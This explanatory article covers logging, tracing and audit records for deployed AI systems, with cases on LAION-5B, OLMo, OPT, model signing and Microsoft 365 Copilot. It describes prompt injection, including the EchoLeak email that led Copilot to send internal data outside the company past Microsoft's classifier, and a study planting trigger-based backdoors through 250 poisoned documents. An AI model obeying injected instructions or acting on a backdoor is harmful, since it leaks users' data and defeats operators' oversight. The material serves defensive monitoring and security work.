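# Logging and Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems: Security Incidents, Drift and Accountability

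## What AI systems log and what monitoring does with the records

A deployed AI system is a model that people or other programs use for real work, such as a chatbot on a shop's website, a coding assistant or a program that scores hospital patients for risk. Like other software, it writes records as it runs. Operators read those records to notice attacks, theft, breakdowns and slow declines in quality. To spot these problems early, they need numbers that a person or a program can scan quickly. They return to the same records later to establish what the system did, what led to it and who is responsible. Settling a dispute months afterwards requires the full detail of one event, stored so that any alteration would be noticed.

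### Logs, metrics, traces and alerts

A log is a time-stamped record of events, written as they happen. A web shop's log might hold one line for every page request, with the time, the visitor's network address and a code for success or failure. A metric is a number measured over time, usually a sum or an average over many events, such as requests per minute or the share of requests that failed. Metrics take little storage and are easy to plot, but they don't show individual events.

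A trace is the set of records of every step in serving one request or completing one task. Each program copies a shared identifier into its own records, which links them. Engineers call each step a span. Spans can contain other spans, so a trace forms a tree.

Monitoring means reading logs and measurements, continuously or at intervals, to notice when something is wrong. Much of it relies on alerts, which are messages sent to a person when a set condition is met, for instance when more than 2% of requests fail for five minutes. A lack of alerts is little evidence by itself that the system is working. One entry in *Posts in 2026* (2026), on the blog of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for logs and measurements, points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

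The false positive rate of an alert, or any other detector, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems. People confuse the two, but a detector can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. When attacks are rare, a detector that flags only a tiny share of harmless cases can still overwhelm its operators with false alarms, because there are so many harmless cases.

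The last basic term is the hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from data and changes if the data change. A log can use a hash to identify a forty-page policy document or an enormous dataset in one line of text, and anyone who later has the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the logged one. This check won't detect a change if someone replaces both the file and its stored hash, because the two will still match.

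### Why ordinary software logs fall short

Developers can usually reproduce an error in a conventional program by running it again with the same input. Language models, however, normally choose each word with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. In agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools, one different word early on can also lead to a different tool call later. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this variability as one reason why testing before release cannot replace monitoring after it. Developers can fix a seed, the number that starts off the random choices, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes requests with the same seed as only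 "more likely" to return the same result. The logged output may therefore be the only record of what the system did.

A second difficulty is that AI systems often give fluent but wrong answers without triggering an error. When a model works from the wrong document, it still returns a well-formed paragraph, and the server records a success with a normal response time. Someone has to know the right answer to notice the fault, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of such reference answers, known as ground truth, among the main barriers to monitoring. Correct labels for live traffic tend to come late, cost a lot or never arrive. Faults in agents can be even harder to notice. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, warns in its documentation of tool calls that silently drop their results, and of errors that appear in one span but never reach the span above it. The agent then writes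 its answer without the missing information, and the customer has no way to tell.

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the customer's message and any web page it has looked up as a single stream of text, and any part of that text can steer it. In a conventional program, the instructions are in code that developers wrote, and a customer's message is only data for that code to process. Attackers exploit the single stream through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A log that holds only timings and status codes leaves out the text that steered the system.

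The aim of logging an agent is to make it auditable, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Besides the final answer, investigators need the tool calls with their parameters and results, the retrieved material that influenced a decision and, where agents hand work to other agents, a record that stays coherent across the handover. They also need some assurance that nobody has edited the record. The log also needs protection because customers' messages and tool parameters make it an attractive target for theft.

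### Four layers of records

The relevant records come from four places: the training run, the training data, the model's endpoint and the application. No common standard sets a minimum for all four, though the EU AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems. A workable minimum might look as follows.

The records of a training run should let the developer establish exactly which model it produced. They need to include the version of the training code, the settings and random seeds, a hash of each dataset, the software and hardware used, the error over time, a hash of the finished weights, the evaluation scores and the name of whoever started the run. They should also include restarts and manual interventions. A run that resumes after a crash may skip or repeat some data, and nobody can reliably detect this from the finished model.

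Data lineage is the record of where data came from, how it was changed and which models were trained on it. A minimal record includes the source and date of collection, the licence, every filter or edit with the version of the code that made it, a hash before and after each step, and a list of the models trained on the result. Developers need this list to find the affected models if a dataset turns out to contain illegal or poisoned material, because a training record alone shows only which datasets a given model used.

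The endpoint is the network address through which users or programs send requests to a model. Its log should hold the time, the account, the sender's network address, the settings, the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models process), the reason the model stopped, any error and the result of any safety filter. It should also hold both the name of the model requested and the name of the model that answered, because a general name can point to different releases over time. OpenTelemetry's example pairs a request for "gpt-4" with an answer from "gpt-4-0613". Some misuse is visible only at this layer, such as a campaign spread over thousands of accounts that may each look like an ordinary customer's.

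The application comes last and consists of whatever a company has built around the model, along with its documents, tools and users. The minimum record is a trace of each task, and the next part of this section explains an example trace field by field.

Identifiers link the records across layers. The model version in an application's trace leads to the endpoint's log and to the training run that produced that version, and the dataset hashes in the training record lead to the lineage. Where an identifier is missing, the link is lost, most likely between one company's records and another's. A company that rents a model holds the application's records but sees only the endpoint data that the provider chooses to return. The provider sees the requests but has little idea what the company did with the answers. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work by Srikumar and colleagues saying that developers,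 hosts and providers each have only partial information.

### A wrongly issued refund

In this invented example, an online shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. Its AI customer-service agent may issue refunds below $200 on its own but must pass larger ones to a person. On 1 November 2026, a customer requests a refund for a $180 coffee machine that arrived 74 days earlier, and the agent issues it. A week later, the accounts department asks why the agent approved the refund.

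The agent handled the request in a dozen seconds. The first model call produced a request to look up the order, and the agent then searched the shop's help pages. The second model call produced a request to issue the refund. Ordinary code checked that request against the shop's rules, the payment tool ran, and a third model call wrote the reply. A full trace would contain the following fields.

| Field | Recorded value | Question it settles |
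|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | One code, on every step | Which records belong to this request? |
| Time of each step | 14:02:07 to 14:02:19 | When did it happen, and in what order? |
| User | Customer account 4471, signed in | On whose behalf did the agent act, and did that person own the order? |
| Agent identifier and version | Refund agent, version 3.2 | Which system acted, and had the shop just changed it? |
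| Model requested and model that answered | General name; dated release | Did the provider switch models underneath the shop? |
| Model settings | Temperature (degree of randomness), seed | How closely can anyone repeat the run? |
| Prompt version and hash | Version 18, with fingerprint | What standing instructions did the agent have? |
| Customer's message | Full text | What did the customer ask for, and did the text contain hidden instructions? |
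| Retrieved documents | "Holiday returns 2025", score 0.91; "Returns policy", score 0.87; a hash of each | What information did the model have in front of it? |
| Tool calls and parameters | Look up order 58213; refund $180 on order 58213 | What did the agent actually do? |
| Tool results | Delivered 19 August 2026; payment succeeded | Did the tools return correct facts, and did the action take effect? |
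| Policy decision | Allowed, under the rule "amount below $200" | Which rule let the refund through, and did a person approve it? |
| Output | "You are within our 90-day return period..." | What did the shop tell the customer? |

An investigator can start from the action and work backwards. The payment went to the right customer for the right amount. The order lookup returned the true delivery date, so the database was not at fault. The customer's message is an ordinary request with nothing hidden in it. The likely source of the error is the top search result, last winter's holiday page, which promised 90 days and expired in January. The agent's reply repeats that figure. The policy check allowed the payment because it tested the amount but not the delivery date.

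So the failure happened only because somebody left an expired page in the search index and somebody wrote a check that covered only half of the returns policy. Investigators can use the trace to find the faulty components, and then the change histories of the index and the check to find the people involved. Establishing which system, operator or person caused a recorded action is called attribution, and even in a small case like this one it requires more than the agent's own log.

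Different values in the same fields would change who or what was responsible. A wrong delivery date in the tool result would suggest an error in the order database, and hidden text in a help page would suggest an attacker. If the agent had behaved properly for months and the answering model had changed the night before, the shop would need to ask its provider about the change. An empty policy field would be the most worrying, since the agent may have reached the payment tool by a route that skipped the check.

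This trace shows that the model received the holiday page, but it does not prove that the page caused the refund. Asking the agent for its reasons does not help much, because the explanation would be more output from the same model and could be wrong. A better test is to run the recorded input fifty times with the holiday page and fifty times without it, and compare how often the model requests the refund. The shop can do that only if it kept the exact text, versions and settings, and if the provider still offers that release of the model.

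Monitoring could probably have caught the fault sooner. A single $180 refund would not noticeably change any metric, but the stale page would have misled the agent whenever a customer asked for a refund late, so the number of refunds on orders older than 30 days should have climbed from almost nothing. An alert on that number would probably have fired within days. Some of the flagged refunds would be legitimate, such as a manager's goodwill payment for a machine that caught fire. The alert's precision would be the share of flagged refunds that broke the policy.

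### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The shop could invent its own names for these fields, as many companies have. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are an attempt to standardize the names, so that a company can change its model provider or monitoring software without rebuilding its records. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates the conventions on the Copilot coding assistant. One question to Copilot produces a tree much like the one for the refund, with the agent's run at the top and a span beneath it for each model call and tool call. The same data provide metrics for response time and token use, which a team can use to catch slowdowns and estimate costs. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also export records through OpenTelemetry.

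Each field in the conventions has a requirement level. For an agent's run, the type of operation and the provider are mandatory. The agent's identifier and version, the conversation identifier and the requested model are mandatory where they exist. The model that answered, the temperature, the token counts and the name of each tool are recommended. Content is opt-in: the standing instructions, messages, outputs, search queries, retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advise against capturing instructions, messages and outputs unless the user switches this on, because such content is bulky and sensitive, and stored conversations can expose people's private affairs.

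With those defaults, the shop's investigator would learn that the agent called a refund tool at 14:02 and that the call raised no error. The investigator could get the order and the amount from the payment system, but could not recover the holiday page from any source. The defaults make sense for software that thousands of developers install without much thought about privacy, but they seem clearly wrong for an agent that moves money.

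OpenTelemetry offers a middle option, which it recommends for live systems with sensitive data or high volumes. The application stores the content separately, under its own access controls, and writes only a reference to it in the trace. Software that supports this should send the content for storage even if sampling, the common practice of keeping only a fraction of traces to save money, drops the trace. This matters for accountability because the trace of a disputed refund is unlikely to be in the sample.

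The text still had gaps as of April 2026. A common format for references to stored content was still planned. For retrieved documents, the suggested minimum was an identifier and a relevance score, so if somebody corrected the holiday page after the event, the trace would point to the corrected version. The hash in the table above is there to prevent this. The span for a tool call had eight fields, none of which recorded who or what had authorised the call, so an organisation that wants the policy decision in its trace has to add it.

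The vocabulary is also still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that version 1.42.0 of the general conventions had moved everything on generative AI into a separate repository, so that the responsible group could work without waiting for the main release cycle. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found the conventions still marked "Development" there, with no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep emitting the older version it already used unless the user opts into the newest, so two products that both follow the conventions may write different field names. Some libraries use the right names with the wrong data types. A company that plans to use these traces as evidence should check the raw output first.

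### What practitioners told NIST

Unsettled formats are part of a wider complaint that Rao and colleagues documented for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI unit. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a large one for NIST's AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten agencies. (An appendix gives the total as over 250, but its attendance figures of 33, 26 and 157 add up to 216.) The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is therefore decent evidence of what practitioners find hard, but much weaker evidence of how often deployed systems fail or which monitoring methods work.

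Out of this material came six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- Security: is it safe from attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
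- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

The report acknowledges that the categories overlap. The refund was a failure of functionality, but it would also have been a security problem if hidden instructions in a help page had caused it. The last category is only distantly related to anything a log can record.

One participant described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others did not know what to measure, or what the plan was once somebody had found an anomaly. Teams compute their metrics in different ways, which prevents a company from building one monitoring platform for all of them. Some of these problems may never go away because good monitoring depends on how a system is used, as Rao and colleagues also stress. For example, a refund agent and a therapy chatbot can use the same trace format but would almost certainly need different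 alarm thresholds, which OpenTelemetry's conventions do not attempt to set.

The finding that logging is fragmented across distributed infrastructure has less evidence behind it, only part of a participant's remark and three papers, but the refund example makes it plausible. The chat server, document search, order database and payment service each write their own log on their own machines. If two clocks differ by a few seconds, the payment can appear to come before its approval. If the payment service fails to copy the trace identifier, somebody has to match records by amount and time, which works for one refund but not for ten thousand. Reconstructing events is harder still with many agents. Rao and colleagues, citing a paper by Biswas, report that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant. Investigators then rely more on records of which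 step called which than on timestamps.

Some AI use never appears in an organisation's logs. Workshop participants raised the case of employees who have an approved AI tool at work but take certain questions to a personal account.

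## Training records and data lineage: LAION-5B and the OLMo models

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion images on the public web. The nonprofit LAION recorded a link and a caption for each image but never distributed the images themselves, so developers training on them had to download them from the links. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators, used parts of the dataset.

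*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B included child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, a Stanford researcher, relied mainly on hashes, which can be compared with lists that child-protection organisations keep for abuse images they have already identified. Ordinary hashes match only exact copies, but Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes a perceptual hash, which changes little when a picture is resized or recompressed. Classifiers and searches for similar pictures turned up more candidates. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the team did not view the images, and that a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual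 Abuse* reports that the study counted 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version of 5.5 billion entries, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The cleaning depended on hashes that LAION had originally computed for every image in early 2023, after a study of poisoning attacks, to detect whether anyone had swapped the picture behind a link. Child-protection groups in Britain and Canada supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse material, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared these lists with its own hashes and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them (LAION, 2024).

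LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, but the bound applies only to exact copies of material on the lists. A picture that nobody had reported would not match, and neither would a resized copy unless its own hash was listed. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had both suspicious keywords and a very high score from an automatic "unsafe" classifier, which probably caught some of what the lists missed.

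### Why the models stayed as they were

None of this changed models that had already been trained on the data. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and deleting a dataset entry afterwards does not change them. A developer would have to retrain the model, try to suppress what it had learned, or withdraw it.

The correction also did not identify the affected models. LAION had no list of who had trained what on its index, and the images were stored on other people's servers and in private copies. Holders of an old copy can compare it with the new index and delete whatever is missing from the new one. LAION deliberately removed tens of millions of harmless links along with the illegal ones, so that nobody could use the comparison as a directory of abuse images. The comparison works well for cleaning a dataset but hardly helps a developer find out whether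 a model was trained on known abuse material. A developer who checked its training list against the 65 million removals would get a huge number of matches, of which at most a few thousandths of one percent could concern such material. To learn more, it would have to go to the organisations that hold the hash lists.

Models trained on the original dataset had to be removed one at a time. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford had advised platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway removed one such version from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, only the day before the cleaned dataset appeared. Runway described this as the planned retirement of research models that were not being maintained. Thiel praised the new dataset but said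 that the "tainted models" still had to be withdrawn.

It is unclear how much the images contributed to those models' output. In the passage that 404 Media quotes, the Stanford report says the images probably had some influence, but that a model can also combine the concepts of children and sexual activity without them. Someone with the exact data, code and settings could test this by training the same model with and without the images.

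### OLMo and OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes all of those things for its OLMo language models. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the November 2025 announcement of its flagship models, calls the package the "model flow". The package includes the training data, the code that filtered and deduplicated them, the training code and logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry confirms that the base model's data are public and documented. The newest release, announced in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026, adds five small models with their checkpoints, code and evaluations. If a bad document turned up in these data, Ai2 could establish which of its own models had trained on it, but not which of the variants other people built from them.

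Open data also make it possible to start from an output and look for related training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for ordinary users. For one model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

1. Starting from each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data. It discards runs that cross a full stop or a line break, cut a word in half or lie inside a longer run.
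2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run. Long runs of rare words get the smallest products. The program keeps the lowest-scoring runs, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, which for an average answer of 458 tokens means 23 runs.
3. For each of these it retrieves up to ten passages, picking at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and passages from the same document.
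5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula based on shared words, by comparing them with the user's question and the answer.

The program doesn't have to read the whole corpus for the first step, because Ai2 sorts every position in the corpus in advance by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. The program can then halve the search range repeatedly, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. If the full phrase isn't there, the program can find the longest part that is by checking the phrase's nearest neighbours in the sorted order. In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors.

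One answer in the paper contains the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool displays ten web pages with the same words. A user can open the pages and judge how reliable they are. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the pages as the cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. Many other pages give the Space Needle's date, so the model would very likely have produced the sentence without these ten in its training data. It may have learned the fact from pages that word it differently, which the tool cannot find.

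Renaming the variables and functions in computer code can easily cause OLMoTrace to miss the true source, because each new name breaks a verbatim match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code renamed in this way. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how near the top a tool ranks the right source.

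The matches can also occur in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the copied tokens in its intermediate reasoning and about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is only a few words long, so it would account for little of the total in any case. Still, an investigator who wants to know why the model chose one option over another would learn little from those matches.

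As with the shop's refund, comparing results with and without the suspect text would give better evidence, but here that requires retraining the model. An older technique, influence functions, estimates the result without retraining, but Liu and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. Recent work on the OLMo models has concentrated on easier questions. In August 2026, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reported that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence on the models' social reasoning. That finding concerns a kind of text, so it would not settle a dispute over one document.

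In September, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes, which comes much closer to establishing a cause than finding matching words does. Late-stage datasets are also small enough to make repeated experiments practical. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct had 1.7 million late-stage documents, compared with 3.1 billion in its first stage.

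### What happened during the run

The dataset shows what a model could have learned from, but not what happened during training. Meta documented the training of OPT-175B, its 2022 language model, by publishing the engineers' 114-page logbook. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says this was done to help other researchers build on the work and to disclose how much computing and human labour it took. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes complete logbooks as rare.

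The run used 992 graphics processors for about two months. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the removal of more than 100 machines from service. Sometimes the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, rose suddenly. The engineers then went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the weights. They also tightened a limit on the size of those changes, tried a different training algorithm and abandoned it, and moved to a newer version of the underlying software partway through.

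The plan was for the learning rate to rise for 2,000 steps and then fall gradually to a tenth of its peak. The actual run differed, so the plan alone is not enough to reconstruct it. Restarts also complicate the data lineage. When engineers return to an earlier checkpoint, they discard whatever the model has learned since then, so a document may have passed through the training program without affecting the final weights.

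*LLM360 K2* (2025) reports similar hardware trouble with an open model of 65 billion parameters, trained after OPT. Failures occurred almost every week, and one broken processor among 480 forced a restart of the whole job. These runs and the LAION case suggest that the minimum training and data records should be fuller.

| Record | What to write down | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifest | Source, date and hash of every document or image | Checking whether a given item was in the training set |
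| Filtering steps | Each rule, its code version, and the number of items before and after | Finding out why a bad item got through |
| Code and configuration | Exact versions, with the time of every change | Rebuilding the run as it happened |
| Random seeds | The seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data | Working out when the model saw an item |
| Loss curves | Training and test error at each step | Locating sudden changes |
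| Restarts | Time, cause, checkpoint used, batches skipped or repeated | Knowing which data affected the final weights |
| Checkpoints | Saved weights and their hashes | Testing when a behaviour first appeared |
| Approvals | Who authorised the data, each intervention and the release | Establishing who answers for a decision |

A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes in a manifest of 3.2 billion documents would take up about 100 gigabytes, which would cost very little to store compared with the cost of training. Developers can also keep the hash of an illegal image after deleting the image. Hash chains can reveal later edits to the log. EU law requires some of this documentation from certain developers.

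### What a signature proves

Even a perfect training log is of little use to somebody who downloads a model and cannot tell whether it is the one in the log. Model signing addresses this problem. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a signing library it had developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the file format.

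The signing program lists a hash of every file in the model and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should hold. The user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key, so an attacker can no longer avoid detection by replacing both a file and its hash. Publishers who don't want to manage a key can use Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

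A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key or identity signed exactly these files. It does not prove that the model is safe, or that it came from the data its publisher describes. Google says the guarantee assumes an uncompromised training infrastructure, since an attacker who alters the weights before signing gets a valid signature on the altered version. A publisher can include a dataset in the signed bundle, but this shows only that the publisher vouched for both the dataset and the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) found no efficient way to cryptographically tie statements about training data to the resulting model. Sharif has proposed an internet standard for an unbroken chain from data to output, but it is an individual's draft. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add training-data sources, among other details, to their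 format.

Signatures also protect only people who check them. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual.

People who run models on their own computers mostly use compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer bits and usually come from a third party. The original developer's signature does not cover these copies. A user could verify a copy by repeating the compression and comparing hashes, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models and found that none recorded enough information to do this. Only 19 stated the version of the compression software, and none recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, which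 can alter the result.

This is largely a failure of record-keeping. Liu and Tsai studied four repositories that disclosed more than most, but could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the detailed compression recipe, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight target files on one common type of processor and five on another.

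### The 250-document poisoning study

Data poisoning is the clearest case where a signature does not help but lineage might. An attacker plants documents on the web, a developer collects them and trains a model on them, and the model acquires a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The developer then signs the model without knowing about the backdoor.

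Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each consisting of a snippet of normal text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

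The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to a particular use. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

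Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and measure, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives later safety training. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

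It is still a strong reason to keep lineage, because a developer who checked a random one in every thousand documents would most likely see none of the 250. If somebody later discovers the trigger, an index like the one behind OLMoTrace could take only seconds to find every document that contains it. The manifest would then show where each document came from, which might lead to more documents from the same attacker, and the lineage would show which models to test.

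Anthropic argues that data poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the documents first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. This holds only if the developer has kept the text itself or can reliably fetch exactly the same text again, since hashes cannot be searched for a phrase.

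## Microsoft 365 Copilot: what an assistant's audit log records and misses

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An employee might ask it to summarise the week's email or find the latest figures for a project. Copilot then searches the mail, files and chats that the employee has permission to open, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Anyone who knows the employee's email address can try to get text into that input by sending them an email.

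### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email containing a prompt injection was enough to steal data this way. If the recipient later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while answering, the instructions hidden in the email could make Copilot send internal information to a server outside the company. The recipient did not have to click on anything.

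The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could have taken any data in Copilot's context, which might include emails, chats and confidential documents. Copilot can only read what its user can read, so an attack on a finance director would have been much worse than one on a new intern.

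Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to install anything. The flaw became public on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study drawn entirely from public reports, found no sign that anyone had used it against a real company.

Microsoft's classifier, which screened incoming text for prompt injections, missed the researchers' email, and later safeguards meant to stop data from leaving also failed. A real attack would still have left traces. The mail system would have logged the incoming message, and Copilot's audit record should have listed that message and the internal files Copilot read. The stored conversation would have contained the manipulated answer, and a network log might have shown the outbound request. Reddy and Gujral therefore advise companies to keep logs of prompts, sources and outbound traffic.

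### Inside the audit record

Copilot's audit record is the most important of these traces because it connects the outside email to the internal files. Microsoft's documentation says the system writes a record automatically for each interaction if the organisation has auditing switched on. The main fields are as follows.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| User and time | The account that used Copilot, and when |
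| AppHost | The program the person was using, such as Word or Outlook |
| AccessedResources | The identifier, name, type and location of each file, email or other item, with the action taken (such as read or modify) and whether it succeeded |
| SensitivityLabelId | A code for the item's confidentiality label, if it has one |
| PolicyDetails | The policy that blocked or restricted access to an item |
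| XPIADetected | True or false for each item: did Microsoft's software detect a prompt injection in it? |
| Messages | An identifier for the prompt and for each answer |
| JailbreakDetected | True or false for each prompt: did the user try to talk the model out of its rules? |
| AISystemPlugin | The extensions in use, including "BingWebSearch" if Copilot searched the web |
| ModelTransparencyDetails | The model's name, version and provider |

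A jailbreak flag points to the employee who typed the prompt. The injection flag is set on individual items, so an investigator knows which of twenty retrieved emails to read first, though the author of a flagged item may have no connection to the company. A value of "false" means only that the software detected nothing. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, so the injection flag would presumably have been false in a real attack.

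The audit record does not contain the text of the prompt or the answer. Microsoft's overview of Copilot compliance can mislead on this point, because it says "prompts and responses are captured in the unified audit log", while the field list has only identifiers for them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found the text in a separate compliance record in the user's mailbox, with part of it encoded in an easily reversible form. Administrators can also view conversations through Purview, Microsoft's compliance software. Microsoft's page on custom agents says Purview "attempts to retrieve" the chat text for an event, so an investigator shouldn't count on finding it.

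OpenTelemetry recommends a similar separation for sensitive systems. This separation lets a security analyst search thousands of records without reading colleagues' conversations. But the audit record alone can show that Copilot read a salary file, not whether any salaries appeared in the answer.

When Copilot reads a file, the log records a Copilot interaction instead of the usual "file accessed" event, so an investigator who searches only for the usual event will miss it. According to an undated Microsoft training page, the record doesn't identify the device, and Copilot use in Teams is not audited when transcripts are off. The page is out of date on another point, that administrators' changes to Copilot are not logged, so a company should test the first two claims before relying on them. Records for AI applications from other companies cost extra and are kept for 180 days.

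For detecting data theft, the audit record's biggest omission is any outbound request the browser makes after it receives Copilot's answer. The record shows whether Copilot searched the web, but no documented field covers the browser's later activity, so investigators have to look for that in other logs.

### The missing file accesses

In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio disclosed that Copilot could summarise a file without the audit record naming the file. He had found the fault on 4 July while testing a product that relied on the log, and reported it to Microsoft the same day.

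Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* is Korman's account of what followed. On 10 July he noticed that Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed staff trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. It would not assign a CVE number, at first because customers had nothing to install, and later because it had rated the fault "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it told him it did not plan to inform customers.

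Michael Bargury, who had founded an AI start-up, found the fault before Korman. The heise online article *AI assistant* reports that he described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix.

In 2024, Microsoft promised to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers didn't need to take any action, and EchoLeak received one on that basis. Korman concedes that Microsoft's refusal to assign a number to an "important" flaw is consistent with this policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. He argues that customers should know when their logs have gaps, because they may need accurate logs for legal reasons, for instance if they hold medical records.

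Korman seems right about this. For most flaws, a fix on the server ends the customer's problem, but fixing a log doesn't restore the entries it already missed. Suppose a company had checked in June 2025 what a departing employee had read, and found nothing suspicious. It would have had good reason to check again, and it might have been able to, because the stored text of Copilot's answers could still contain a summary of a file missing from the log. But it wouldn't think to look unless it had heard about the fault. The number of affected records is much less clear. Korman says the fault could occur by chance, but he gives no count.

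Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix once, with one user, a few days later, and this time the record listed the files Copilot had used. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) gives a reason to keep testing after a repair. It examined Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. The team changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain. The log was missing four kinds of event: changing how users sign in to an agent, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it.

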